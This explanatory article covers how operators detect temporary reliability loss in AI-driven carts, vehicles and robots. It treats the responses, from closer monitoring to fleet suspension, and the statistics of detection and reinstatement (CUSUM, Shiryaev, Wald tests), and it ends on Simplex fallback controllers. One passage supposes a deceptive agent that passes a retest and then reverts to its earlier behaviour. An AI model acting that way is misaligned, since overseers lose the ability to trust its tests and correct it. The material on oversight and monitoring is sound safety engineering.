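# Restricting or suspending AI agents whose reliability is temporarily degraded

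## What temporary degradation is and what can be done about it

AI agents drive vehicles, move machinery and help run infrastructure. Any of them can become less reliable for a few minutes, days or weeks and then recover. During that time, a person or another piece of software has to decide whether the agent continues as before, continues with fewer powers, or stops. In a hypothetical example, a driverless cart moves pallets from a cold store to a loading bay. When it enters the warm, damp air of the bay, water condenses on its camera, and its vision software can recognise a person only at two metres instead of the usual eight. The lens will clear in about ten minutes. Until then, the cart performs worse than it did in its acceptance tests, although no part of it is broken.

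Temporary degradation is a fall in an agent's reliability below its normal level that its operator expects to be reversible. Reliability is used here in its ordinary engineering sense. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and vehicles that run on learned models, defines it as the continuity and correctness of the required service over time.

The word "expects" matters because a fogged lens and a scratched lens can produce much the same picture. A scratch is permanent, so waiting does not help and someone has to replace the lens. The operator often has to act before anyone can tell whether the problem is temporary. According to the survey, high-risk work should not continue unchanged merely because the cause is still unknown.

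Temporary degradation differs from a gap in ability that was there from the start. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of an image classifier that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. That classifier had no better state to return to, so suspending it for an afternoon would not have helped. The distinction is less clear when a gap shows only in certain conditions. A model trained on pictures without fog has the gap all the time, but its reliability drops when there is fog and recovers when the fog lifts, and the operator can respond much as they would to a wet lens. It makes sense to count this as temporary degradation too, as long as everyone remembers that it will recur in fog until engineers retrain the model.

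Disobedience and deception also differ from temporary degradation. The fogged cart still steers for its assigned bay, but does it badly. An agent that pursued some other goal or concealed its errors might pass a retest and then return to its earlier behavior, so the normal remedy for degradation (repair, test, return to work) would give little assurance that the problem was fixed.

Employers face a similar problem with human workers. A crane driver who has not slept is not incompetent or insubordinate, but is temporarily unfit to work. Fitness-for-duty rules require workers to be physically and mentally able to do a safety-critical job at the time they do it, even if they are licensed. Unlike one driver's tiredness, which does not spread to other drivers, a single faulty update can degrade a thousand carts overnight.

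### Causes

Sensors get dirty, drift out of calibration, drop out, or attach the wrong time to their readings. The National Academies point out that even a clean camera gets an ambiguous picture in low light, rain, smoke or dust. A complete dropout is easier to detect than a gradual fault, because the signal disappears. In a gradual fault, the readings stay plausible while accuracy and safety margins decline. Adding more sensors gives limited protection because they may share components and procedures. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists clocks, power supplies, processors and calibration procedures as examples. When something shared fails, it can produce a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables many units, or an agent and its backup, at the same time.

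Unfamiliar conditions degrade an agent even when its hardware works properly. Researchers call the mismatch between the training data and the data a system meets in use "distribution shift". *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, cites a benchmark called The Colosseum, which tests robot models on 20 tasks while varying 14 factors. Five models lost 30 to 50 per cent of their success rate under such changes, and at least 75 per cent when changes were combined. It is less certain how far these figures apply to real robots, because when the benchmark's developers also tried one model on a physical robot, its simulated and real responses agreed only moderately across four tasks.

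A shift in inputs can make an agent less reliable even when every kind of input is familiar. Learning methods trade accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, so the error rate rises when rare cases become frequent. For example, a warehouse model that works well for most of the year may do worse in the two weeks before Christmas, when the share of oddly shaped parcels rises from 1% to 10%.

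To reverse a bad software update, the operator has to restore a whole compatible configuration. Reinstalling the old model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) may not be enough, because the model has to work with the rest of the system. Before a robot switches to a new version, Gao and colleagues want a check that its observation and action formats, motor controller conventions, monitors and filters all match that version. If a new cart model gives steering angles in degrees while the controller still reads radians, for example, the cart may be undriveable even if the model is excellent.

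Lost communications matter because many robots run their larger models on a remote server, which reduces the load on the robot's own computer and battery but exposes it to delays, queues and outages. A cart that loses its wireless signal behind steel racking may be unable to plan a new route, but it should still be able to brake. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes a design rule that losing the link should disable the abilities that depended on it and leave balance, braking and load support working on board. Gao and colleagues caution that holding still safely when disconnected does not show that a robot can finish its task.

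The computers that run the model can also fail or slow down. A processor that overheats slows down to cool off, an effect that short benchmark runs miss. The model's answers may still be correct but come too late. A cart moving at two metres per second travels another metre if a command arrives half a second late. Average response time is therefore a poor measure of this risk, because the harm comes from occasional very slow responses.

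The last cause is decline over a long task, which is easy to confuse with the accumulation of small risks over many steps. If a job has ten stages and a robot has a 95 per cent chance of completing each one, it will complete the whole job about 60 per cent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), even if its reliability never degrades. Degradation means that the 95 per cent falls as the hours pass, because of sensor drift, wear, heat or the build-up of stored data in memory. The signs are often small and need not be failures in themselves. They include repeated replanning, slower task completion, a weaker grip and more frequent corrections by staff.

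### Responses, from the mildest to the most severe

A runtime monitor checks whether people can still rely on a running agent. It can trigger the milder responses by itself, but the more severe a response is, the more it depends on a person or an organisation. The speeds below are typical orders of magnitude, since the exact figures depend on the machine.

| Response | What changes | Who can order it | How fast it acts |
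|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | The agent keeps full duty under more frequent checks | Runtime monitor; supervisor | At once, but with no effect on the agent's next action |
| Restriction | The agent keeps working with fewer powers, lower speed or fewer permitted conditions | Runtime monitor; supervisor | A fraction of a second if automatic; minutes if a person decides |
| Handover | A person or another system takes control | The agent's own software; runtime monitor; the person who takes over | Almost at once to another system; seconds or longer to a person |
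| Safe stop | The machine comes to a stable halt | Local protective devices; runtime monitor; anyone at an emergency button | Starts in a fraction of a second; ends when the machine has come to rest |
| Suspension of one unit | The unit does no work until it meets stated conditions | Supervisor; maintenance staff; operating company | Minutes |
| Suspension of a fleet | All units with the suspected fault do no work | Operating company; manufacturer; regulator | Seconds or minutes to send the command; hours to weeks to decide |

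The order reflects how much function is lost, not how safe the result is, because stopping in the wrong place can be more dangerous than proceeding slowly.

Closer monitoring is useful only if it leads to action. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists what the designer should write down for each monitored condition: the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the alarm threshold, the required response and its deadline, and the person or component with authority to resolve the matter. Even an accurate alarm is useless if it comes too late for safe intervention.

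Restriction works because a slower or less ambitious agent can tolerate worse information. The distance that the cart needs to stop is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is its speed, *t* the time between recognising an obstacle and braking, and *a* the deceleration. With *t* at half a second and *a* at one metre per second squared, a cart moving at two metres per second needs three metres. That is well within the eight metres it can see through a clear lens, but more than the two metres it can see when the lens is fogged. At one metre per second it needs only one metre, so it can keep working at half speed. If the lens clouds over further and the view shrinks below a metre, half speed is too fast, so a degraded mode needs its own stated limit. The National Academies make a similar case for a road vehicle that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. It should slow down and approach, and at night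 it might turn up its headlights, so that its caution also gives it better information.

Handover gives control to someone else, who has to be ready for it. The recipient needs to learn the machine's current state, the hazard, the active task, the available actions and the time left. Both sides also need an explicit record of who is in control, or each may wait for the other to act. Rules for cars already cover failed handovers. In a Level 3 car, the system drives and a person must be ready to take over on request. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, a mandatory Chinese standard of July 2026 requires such a system to bring the car to a safe state by itself if that person does not respond.

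A safe stop has to work without the agent's help. Collision reflexes, force limits and watchdogs (timers that trip when the main software stops responding) should work independently of the model, and the system has to detect a hazard and respond before it becomes unrecoverable. People can't react fast enough to do this for contact, balance and collisions. They are better placed to decide what happens afterwards, including whether to suspend the unit.

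Unlike a stop, a suspension has conditions for ending. Reinstatement, the return to full duty, should follow only when the operator has dealt with the cause and someone has renewed the agent's authority to act. Dealing with the cause may mean recalibration, a new part or an inspection. Gao and colleagues consider a successful program restart weak evidence of recovery, because the robot also needs fresh observations and has to reject results left over from before the fault. Automatic retries also need a limit, since each failed attempt can add wear, delay or another bump.

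Whether to suspend a whole fleet depends on whether the carts are likely to share the cause of the fault. Condensation on one cart is little reason to suspend a cart in a dry building, but a steering fault that appeared with last night's update is a strong reason to suspect every cart that received it. Suspending forty carts means finding forty drivers, and few warehouses keep that many in reserve. A remote stop command also depends on the network, so each cart needs its own rule for what to do if it loses the signal. Regulators have the least direct view of the machines and depend on what companies tell them. The law firm Sidley notes that draft United Nations rules on automated driving require manufacturers to monitor their systems in service and report safety-relevant occurrences to the authorities.

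### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

How far up this scale an operator can go depends on whether the machine can stop safely. A fail-safe design is one that can. The standard example is a factory robot arm bolted to the floor. When the power goes off, brakes hold the joints, and the usual consequence is a late order. There are exceptions, such as an arm that is holding something hot or fragile.

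A fail-operational system must keep working after a fault. An aircraft cannot safely stop in flight, so its flight controls must keep working, perhaps with fewer functions, until it lands. Similarly, a two-legged robot falls over if it cuts its motors, and a robot carrying a person cannot simply let go. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives controlled retreat, safe unloading and stable support as alternatives to an immediate halt.

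Keeping a function running takes more resources than stopping it. When an agent is restricted or suspended, a fallback takes over, which may be a person, a safe stop or a simpler controller. The fallback must be good enough to do the job and must not share the fault that degraded the agent. It also needs power and cooling held in reserve. A robot that accepts a job with just enough battery to finish it has too little to retreat if something goes wrong halfway.

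Road vehicles fall between the arm and the aircraft. A car can stop, but it needs several seconds of working steering and brakes to do so somewhere sensible, so it has to be fail-operational until it has stopped and can be fail-safe after that.

### The operational design domain and the minimal risk condition

Engineers of automated vehicles use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions (roads, weather, speeds) in which a system is designed to work. A simple example from the National Academies is freeways in daytime and good weather. The draft United Nations rules call for manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. An official text on driver assistance in EUR-Lex, the European Union's database of law, allows only automated driving systems to let the driver disengage, on the grounds that only they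 can manage every situation reasonably expected within the domain without further input from the driver.

A restriction often just narrows the domain in which an agent may operate, for example by ruling out night driving for a week or trips above a certain speed. Enforcing it requires detecting the domain's boundary, and the detector may be a learned component that makes its own errors. A vehicle can use satellite positioning to confirm that it is on a freeway, but it has to judge fog with a camera, and fog makes the camera less reliable. An agent can also be degraded while inside its domain. A cart in a loading bay can be on its permitted floor at its permitted speed and still have something on its lens. For robots, the description of the domain also has to cover tools, payloads and nearby people, because testing a robot with one gripper does not show how it will perform with another.

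The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in a taxonomy of automated driving, lists mechanical breakdown, failure of the driving system, departure from the operational design domain and an unresponsive human driver as reasons for ending a trip this way. In January 2020, *Minimal risk condition* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, defined it as a state in which the likelihood of a collision is minimised. By June, the definition had become a stable, stopped condition that a driver or system reaches to reduce the risk of a crash. The later definition is easier to check and easier to meet, since many stops reduce risk without minimising it.

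Where the vehicle should stop remains fairly open. According to iTeh Standards' summary, the international standard ISO 23793-1:2024 distinguishes a stop in the traffic lane from a stop on the road shoulder. For the United Nations rules, which use the term "mitigated risk condition", GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance that the vehicle should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on. Possible stopping places include the lane, the shoulder, somewhere off the highway and the nearest parking spot.

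This latitude creates a difficulty when the driving system itself has degraded. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) separates two meanings of the term. The "attainable" condition is the best that can be reached given the limits of the driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The "expected" condition is the best that could be reached if the driving system's limits were ignored. Suppose a car's right-hand cameras fail on a motorway with an empty hard shoulder. The car is mechanically able to reach the shoulder, so stopping there is the expected condition, but without those cameras the system may only be able to stop in its lane. At the time, J3016, the widely used standard on levels of driving automation, defined the term in the attainable sense. Stopping in the lane would therefore count as success, and the more degraded the system was, the less it would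 have to do to meet the definition.

Reporting rules can have the same weakness. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records an April 2026 proposal in which the engineering body SAE observed that the draft United Nations text required no report when a vehicle reached its stopped condition in an unsafe place.

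## The mathematics of detecting decline and deciding to stop

A cart that normally fails one task in a hundred will sometimes fail twice in an hour by chance. If a sensor drifts out of calibration and the cart begins to fail five tasks in a hundred, the first few failures look the same as bad luck. An operator who stops the cart after every failure will stop a healthy machine about once every hundred tasks, but waiting to be certain will leave a faulty machine running for far too long. Statisticians call this problem sequential change detection. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, traces the field to factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s.

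In the examples below, a failed task means a pallet left in the wrong place or an abandoned job, not an accident. All the figures for the cart are invented.

### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a method that E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It keeps a running score that rises with each failure and falls with each success. Each step is a log-likelihood ratio, which is the natural logarithm of the result's probability if the agent is degraded divided by its probability if the agent is normal. If the failure rate is 1% when the agent is normal and 5% when it is degraded, a failure adds ln(0.05/0.01), or 1.609, and a success adds ln(0.95/0.99), or −0.041.

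The score never goes below zero. If *z* is the step for the latest task, the new score is

*W*(new) = max(0, *W*(old) + *z*)

and the monitor raises the alarm when *W* reaches a threshold *h*. With *h* at 6.9, a bad run might look like this:

| Task that fails | Score just before | Score just after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.61 |
| 25 | 1.03 | 2.64 |
| 31 | 2.44 | 4.04 |
| 60 | 2.89 | 4.50 |
| 72 | 4.05 | 5.66 |
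| 80 | 5.37 | 6.98 (alarm) |

Thirty-nine successes in a row cancel one failure, so failures further apart than that do not accumulate. It takes at least five failures to trigger the alarm, because four add up to 6.44, which is below the threshold.

The floor at zero keeps a long run of good service from delaying detection. Without it, the score would fall by an average of 0.025 per task while the cart is healthy, reaching about −25 after 1,000 tasks. If the cart then degraded, the score would take about 600 tasks to climb back to zero.

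An older method, the Shewhart chart, looks only at the latest result or batch of results. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) notes that the chart loses information by ignoring earlier results, which matters most when the change is small. With single pass-or-fail results, the chart must either raise an alarm at every failure or never raise one.

### False alarms against delay

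A low threshold detects degradation sooner but also stops more healthy agents. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated readings whose average shifts by a tenth of their normal spread at the 500th reading. The shift is too small to see in a plot of the readings. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected it after 60 more readings. A threshold of 1 would have detected the shift sooner, but it produced a false alarm at reading 112.

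*Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (Lorden, 1971) gave the trade-off its standard form. The operator sets the average number of tasks that should pass before a false alarm on a healthy agent, then looks for the rule with the shortest detection delay. Lorden measured the delay in the worst case, across all possible times of the change and all possible histories before it. For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the score at zero when the agent degrades.

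The proof, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe it, starts with a one-off test that has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of ever raising an alarm on a healthy agent. A new copy of this test starts at every task, and the procedure stops as soon as any copy raises an alarm. Lorden proved that the average wait for a false alarm is then at least 1,000 tasks. CUSUM is equivalent to running all the copies at once, and a threshold of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, keeps each copy's chance of a false alarm within one in 1,000.

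The delay depends on how fast the score climbs. At a failure rate of 5%, the average gain per task is 0.05 × 1.609 − 0.95 × 0.041, or 0.0413. Dividing 6.9 by 0.0413 gives a delay of about 167 tasks, of which about 8 are failures. The average gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easy it is to tell the two conditions apart. Lorden showed that, when the required interval between false alarms is long, no other rule can have a worst-case delay much shorter than ln(interval) divided by this divergence.

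The guarantee of 1,000 tasks is very loose. For this example, a direct calculation that treats the score as a random walk gives an average of roughly 70,000 tasks between false alarms and an average detection delay of about 160 tasks. An operator who can accept a false alarm every 1,000 tasks on average could lower the threshold to about 2.9, which reduces the average delay to about 60 tasks and 3 failures. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky, George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for any required average interval between false alarms, provided that the threshold makes the actual average equal to it.

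Lengthening the guaranteed interval between false alarms adds fairly little detection delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the interval. Making the interval ten times as long adds about 56 tasks. The size of the decline affects the delay far more. With *h* at 6.9 and a monitor designed for the decline in question, a rise from 1% to 2% takes nearly 1,800 tasks to detect, while a rise from 1% to 20% takes about 16.

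### Why rare failures need indirect signals

Counting failures works poorly when each failure is a serious accident. Suppose a vehicle normally has one accident per million trips and a fault raises this to five. The ratio is the same as before, so detecting the fault with reasonable confidence still requires eight or nine accidents, but these now take about 1.7 million trips to occur. No threshold solves this problem, because accidents are the monitor's only evidence and they are rare.

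The operator therefore has to monitor something that happens more often and changes with the risk, such as hard braking, near misses, disagreement between two sensors, or corrections by staff. If the cart brakes hard on 1% of trips when working normally and on 5% when its camera is failing, the earlier calculation applies unchanged, and the alarm comes after about 167 trips, possibly before any accident.

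Continuous measurements can be quicker still, because every reading carries some information, whereas a success in a pass-or-fail record carries very little. Xie and colleagues use an example in which the average of a reading shifts by three-quarters of its normal spread. The divergence is then 0.28 per reading, and a threshold of 6.9 gives a delay of about 25 readings. At ten readings a second, that is two and a half seconds. (Neighbouring camera frames resemble each other, so the real figure would be longer.)

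An indirect signal such as hard braking may not reliably track accidents. Carts brake more in a crowded warehouse, and the rise may reflect good driving. Conversely, a cart whose camera fails to detect people at all won't brake for them, so the signal looks excellent while the danger grows. An operator has to check the signal against real accidents or realistic tests, and recheck it when the software or the workplace changes.

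*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem, that a monitor can't directly observe what matters. In its example, a plane approaches a runway with vehicles on it, and the monitor receives only noisy camera estimates of where the vehicles are. The monitor uses the sequence of estimates to calculate the probability that the plane will come too close to a vehicle within a set number of steps, and raises an alarm if this probability passes a threshold. The calculation uses a hidden Markov model, in which the true situation moves between states that can't be observed directly, and each state makes some observations more likely than others.

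### When to switch to the fallback

Whether stopping is worthwhile also depends on what takes over, so an alarm threshold alone cannot settle it. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is currently degraded. Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be its accident rates per hour when normal and when degraded (unrelated to the threshold *h*), and let *f* be the fallback's accident rate per hour. Let *c* be the harm from switching, including late deliveries and the risks of the handover itself, expressed in equivalent accidents per hour.

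If the agent continues, the expected accident rate is (1 − *p*)*h*₀ + *ph*₁. If the fallback takes over, the total cost is *f* + *c*. Switching is better when the first figure exceeds the second, which rearranges to

*p* > (*f* − *h*₀ + *c*) / (*h*₁ − *h*₀).

Suppose, again with invented figures, that *h*₀ is 0.000001, *h*₁ is 0.001, *f* is 0.0001 and *c* is 0.0001 per hour. The right-hand side is 0.000199/0.000999, or about 20%, so the operator should switch once the probability that the agent is degraded reaches that level. Four out of five switches made at that threshold will be unnecessary, but they are still worth making because a degraded agent is a thousand times as dangerous as a normal one.

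Now suppose the fallback is a tired driver on an unfamiliar machine, with *f* at 0.0009. The threshold rises to 100%, and switching is never worthwhile, even when the degradation is certain. A better monitor wouldn't help, and the operator would do better to spend the money on improving the fallback. The same thing happens if whatever degrades the agent also degrades the fallback. Fog makes a human driver worse too, so the operator has to use the fallback's accident rate in fog, not its yearly average.

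The cost *c* has two parts. The running cost, such as slower work, continues for as long as the fallback is in use. The one-off cost of transferring control has to be spread over the time that the fallback will be in charge. Suppose the running cost is 0.00006 per hour and each transfer costs 0.00008. If the fallback runs for two hours, the transfer adds 0.00004 per hour and the threshold is 20%, as before. If the lens will clear in ten minutes, the transfer adds 0.00048 per hour and the threshold rises to 64%. Short episodes therefore favour restriction over handover if the one-off cost of slowing the cart is close to zero. The same inequality applies to restriction, with *f* as the slowed agent's accident rate.

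Choosing *c* means deciding how many late pallets are as bad as an accident, which can't be settled mathematically. The inequality also compares the two options only for the coming hour, so it leaves out the value of what the operator would learn by watching a few more tasks.

The CUSUM score is not a probability, so *p* in the inequality has to be calculated another way. One option is Albert Shiryaev's rule, which Xie and colleagues describe. It assumes a rate at which degradation begins, updates *p* with Bayes' rule after every task, and raises the alarm when *p* crosses a threshold. If the assumption is right, this gives the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm.

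Suppose degradation begins on average once in 1,000 tasks and failure rates are 1% and 5%, as before. After a long run of successes, *p* settles at about 2.4%. One failure raises it to 11%, and a second immediately afterwards raises it to 39%. If the second failure comes within about 36 tasks of the first, *p* passes the 20% threshold. This rule is much quicker than the CUSUM alarm at 6.9, but it also removes a healthy cart from service about once in 400 tasks. The assumed frequency of degradation has a large effect. If degradation begins only once in 10,000 tasks, passing the same threshold takes three failures in close succession.

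### Showing that the agent has recovered

An agent that has been taken off a task produces no new evidence about how well it would do that task, so someone has to arrange trials. These can be run on a test course, under restrictions, or by having the agent make decisions that nobody carries out.

The simplest calculation assumes no failures in the trials. If the true failure rate is *r*, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*, the operator needs this probability to be 5% or less, so *n* must be at least about 3/*r*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 failure-free tasks. Showing that the accident rate is below one per million hours takes three million hours without an accident, or about 340 years for a single cart.

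If the cart's normal failure rate is 1%, a fully recovered cart has only a 5% chance of completing the 300 failure-free tasks needed to show that its rate is below 1%. A more sensible test would rule out the degraded rate of 5%, which takes 59 failure-free tasks for 95% confidence. A recovered cart passes that test only 55% of the time. Allowing one failure in 93 tasks gives the same confidence and lets 76% of recovered carts pass.

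Running the score in reverse avoids a fixed number of trials. Each success adds 0.041, each failure subtracts 1.609, and the operator reinstates the cart when the total reaches ln 20, or 3.0. A cart that still fails 5% of its tasks has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that total. A recovered cart reaches it after 73 straight successes, or after about 120 tasks on average, allowing for occasional failures. This is a one-sided version of Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s. Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain that Wald's two-sided test needs the fewest observations on average of any test with the same error rates, if the observations are independent and the two failure rates are known.

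The chance that a cart is healthy after passing a test at 95% confidence depends on how likely recovery was before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%. If a technician has replaced the faulty part and such repairs work half the time, a cart that passes the 59-task test has about a 92% chance of having recovered. If nobody found the cause and the chance of spontaneous recovery was only 10%, the chance after a pass is about 56%, so a good test record is a poor substitute for finding out what went wrong.

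The conditions of the trials matter as much as their number. Three hundred error-free tasks in a dry warehouse provide almost no evidence about whether a cart will fail when it enters a humid loading bay.

### Separate thresholds for stopping and restarting

If the operator stops the agent when *p* exceeds 20% and restarts it as soon as *p* falls below 20%, they will switch it on and off repeatedly when the estimate hovers around that threshold. Each transfer of control is disruptive and gives people another chance to misunderstand who is in control. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence that the agent is healthy to restart it than to keep it running, which engineers call hysteresis.

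The switching inequality determines the size of the gap between the stopping and restarting thresholds. The running cost of the fallback applies to both decisions, so it raises both thresholds equally. The transfer cost discourages switching in either direction, so it raises the threshold for stopping and lowers the one for restarting. In the example with a two-hour stay, the operator adds the transfer cost of 0.00004 per hour when deciding whether to stop and subtracts it when deciding whether to restart. The agent stops at about 20% and restarts at about 12%, assuming it then stays in service for about two hours as well.

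The same arrangement works for a direct measurement. A cart might slow down when its camera's range drops below three metres, and return to full speed only when the range has stayed above four metres for a minute. A wider gap means fewer switches, but it keeps healthy agents idle or restricted for longer. If *p* can't fall to the restart threshold without new trials, the gap can keep an agent out of service indefinitely.

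After reinstating an agent, the operator can start the CUSUM score above zero, because a recently repaired machine is more likely to fail again. Starting at half the threshold roughly halves the detection delay if the fault is still there, but causes more false alarms in the early weeks.

### When the assumptions fail

All of these calculations assume that the operator knows the normal and degraded failure rates, that tasks succeed or fail independently, and that the agent changes suddenly from one condition to the other. None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice.

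If the assumed failure rates are wrong, the monitor can stop working without anyone noticing. In the CUSUM designed for a rise from 1% to 5%, the score tends to rise only when the failure rate is above about 2.5%. If the cart degrades to 2%, its failure rate has doubled, but the score still tends to fall, and an alarm comes only by chance. A cart whose ordinary failure rate is really 3% will set off a false alarm about every 500 tasks.

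Lorden handled an unknown degraded rate by calculating the score for every plausible rate and taking the highest. This method is still optimal when the intervals between false alarms are long, but each score can no longer be calculated by a simple update to the previous one, so the amount of computation grows. Xie and colleagues describe versions that use only a recent window of results. Lorden and Moshe Pollak later proposed a method that needs less computation, which estimates the degraded rate from past results and uses the estimate to score the next one. *Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms* (2025) applies an adaptive, windowed CUSUM of this kind to groups of robots.

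Another approach is to design the test for the hardest case within a range of possible rates. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) derives such a CUSUM test, which is as simple to run as the ordinary one. It generally performs worse than a test built on the correct rates, but this is acceptable when those rates are unknown.

Defining an agent's "normal" performance can be just as hard, especially when it has just had an update. Mei (2006) studied this case in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*. Mei fixed the detection delay and minimised false alarms, whereas the usual approach is to fix the false alarm rate and minimise the delay. Fixing the delay first suits safety work rather well, because a company may be able to say that it must detect a faulty cart within 50 tasks, and then find out how many false alarms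 it has to tolerate.

Skurka and colleagues replace the exact probabilities in their model with ranges learned from simulated runs, and use the highest risk that any model within those ranges would give. The resulting estimate is never lower than the one an ideal monitor would make from the same observations, but only if the real system's probabilities lie within the ranges. Engineers must also specify the possible states and the transitions between them in advance, and the method gives zero probability to any kind of failure they leave out.

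Failures that come in clusters are not independent. A broken pallet in an aisle may cause three failed tasks in a row, and a standard CUSUM counts them as three separate pieces of evidence. The correction is to score each result given the results before it. Suppose that a healthy cart has a 30% chance of failing again straight after a failure, and a degraded cart 40%. The second failure then adds only ln(0.40/0.30), or 0.29, instead of 1.609. Xie and colleagues report that Tze Leung Lai proved such a generalised CUSUM to be optimal for long intervals between false alarms, under certain technical conditions. The operator still needs to know how failures cluster in both healthy and degraded carts, and few operators will have the data for degraded ones. Clustering also weakens the 3/*r* rule, because 300 successes in one quiet afternoon are weaker evidence than 300 spread over a month.

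Pooling results across a fleet can speed up detection when carts degrade together. If a faulty update affects 100 carts at once, a monitor that pools their results still needs about 167 tasks to detect the problem, but that is fewer than two per cart. Pooling is much too slow for detecting a single bad cart. One cart failing at 5% among 99 healthy ones raises the fleet's failure rate from 1% to 1.04%, and detecting that difference would take some 850,000 pooled tasks. A fleet operator therefore needs a monitor for each cart as well as one for the whole fleet.

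When decline is gradual, the score doesn't begin to climb steadily until the failure rate reaches the break-even point of 2.5%. If wear raises the cart's failure rate by one percentage point every 100 tasks, this takes 150 tasks. A monitor designed for a smaller decline reacts earlier but takes longer to detect a sudden large one. Running two scores side by side covers both cases but produces more false alarms in total.

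Temporary degradation also violates the assumption in Lorden's criterion that a change lasts until someone detects it. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) points out that the usual criteria may not suit a change that ends by itself, if an alarm after it ends is as bad as no alarm. It aims instead for a high probability of detecting the change while it lasts. For the cart with the fogged lens, this rules out counting failures. The cart moves a pallet every two minutes, so it attempts only five tasks before the lens clears, and all five would have to fail to reach the alarm threshold of 6.9. To catch the fog in time, the monitor has to measure the sharpness of the camera image.

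## Fallback controllers and safe stops

A monitor that measures image sharpness may detect the fog on a cart's lens within a second. Whether that is soon enough depends on the cart's speed, its brakes and whatever takes over. A cart moving at two metres per second needs two metres to brake, so it will hit a shelf if the alarm comes half a metre away. The switching inequality compares accident rates and does not include such deadlines. Control engineers therefore build monitors that check, many times a second, whether a simple, trusted controller could still keep the machine safe if it took over now. The monitor hands over control while the simple controller can still do so.

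### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, from industrial control software of the 1990s. New software runs the system, and a simpler program stands by in case it misbehaves. *Evolving dependable real-time systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1996) traces the need for it to companies that built control systems from commercial components to save money and had to install the vendors' upgrades even though some contained bugs. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) shows how to introduce an upgrade while the system is running, using a thin-film process from semiconductor manufacturing as its example.

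An AI agent can take the place of the new software. The design then has three parts: an agent that is capable but that nobody has verified, a fallback controller that is less capable but simple enough to verify, and a runtime monitor that decides which of them controls the machine. Engineers certify the monitor and the fallback in advance, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains. One cycle of control goes like this:

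1. The monitor reads the state of the machine, such as its position and speed.
2. The agent proposes a command.
3. The monitor works out where the machine could be by the next cycle if it carried out that command.
4. If the fallback could still keep the machine safe from all of those places, the machine carries out the command.
5. If not, the monitor discards the command and the fallback takes over.

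The monitor predicts what will happen because a machine cannot undo a movement. By the time a bad steering command has a visible effect, the car may already be off the road. A sorting program, by contrast, can check its result before anyone uses it and sort the list again by a slower method if the result is wrong.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that any unverified controller may run a machine as long as the machine stays inside the region that engineers have verified. This suits temporary degradation well, because switching to the fallback controller protects against a fogged lens, a faulty update or an overheated processor, even when the operator can't yet tell which of these is the problem.

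### The recoverable set

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines two terms used in the switching rule. An admissible state satisfies all safety constraints and operating limits. The recoverable set is a subset of the admissible states, and once the machine is in it, the fallback can keep it there indefinitely. A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a wall one metre away is in an admissible state, because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the recoverable set.

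Suppose the fallback only brakes in a straight line at 6 m/s². A car at speed *v* needs *v*²/12 metres to stop, so it is recoverable if the nearest stationary obstacle is at least that far ahead. At 30 m/s, this is 75 metres. If detecting the problem and switching to the fallback take 1.2 seconds, the car covers another 36 metres first, so the monitor has to act when the obstacle is at least 111 metres away. If it acts at 90 metres, which is 21 metres too late, the brakes come on with 54 metres left and the car hits the obstacle at about 16 m/s, even though the brakes, the fallback and the monitor all worked as designed.

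The figure of 111 metres also assumes that the agent holds its speed during the delay, but a degraded agent may accelerate. If it does so at 3 m/s² for those 1.2 seconds, the car travels 38 metres and reaches 33.6 m/s. It then needs another 94 metres to stop, for a total of 132 metres. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, a common way to allow for this is to shrink the recoverable set by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long each control cycle lasts. The monitor switches when the machine leaves the smaller set.

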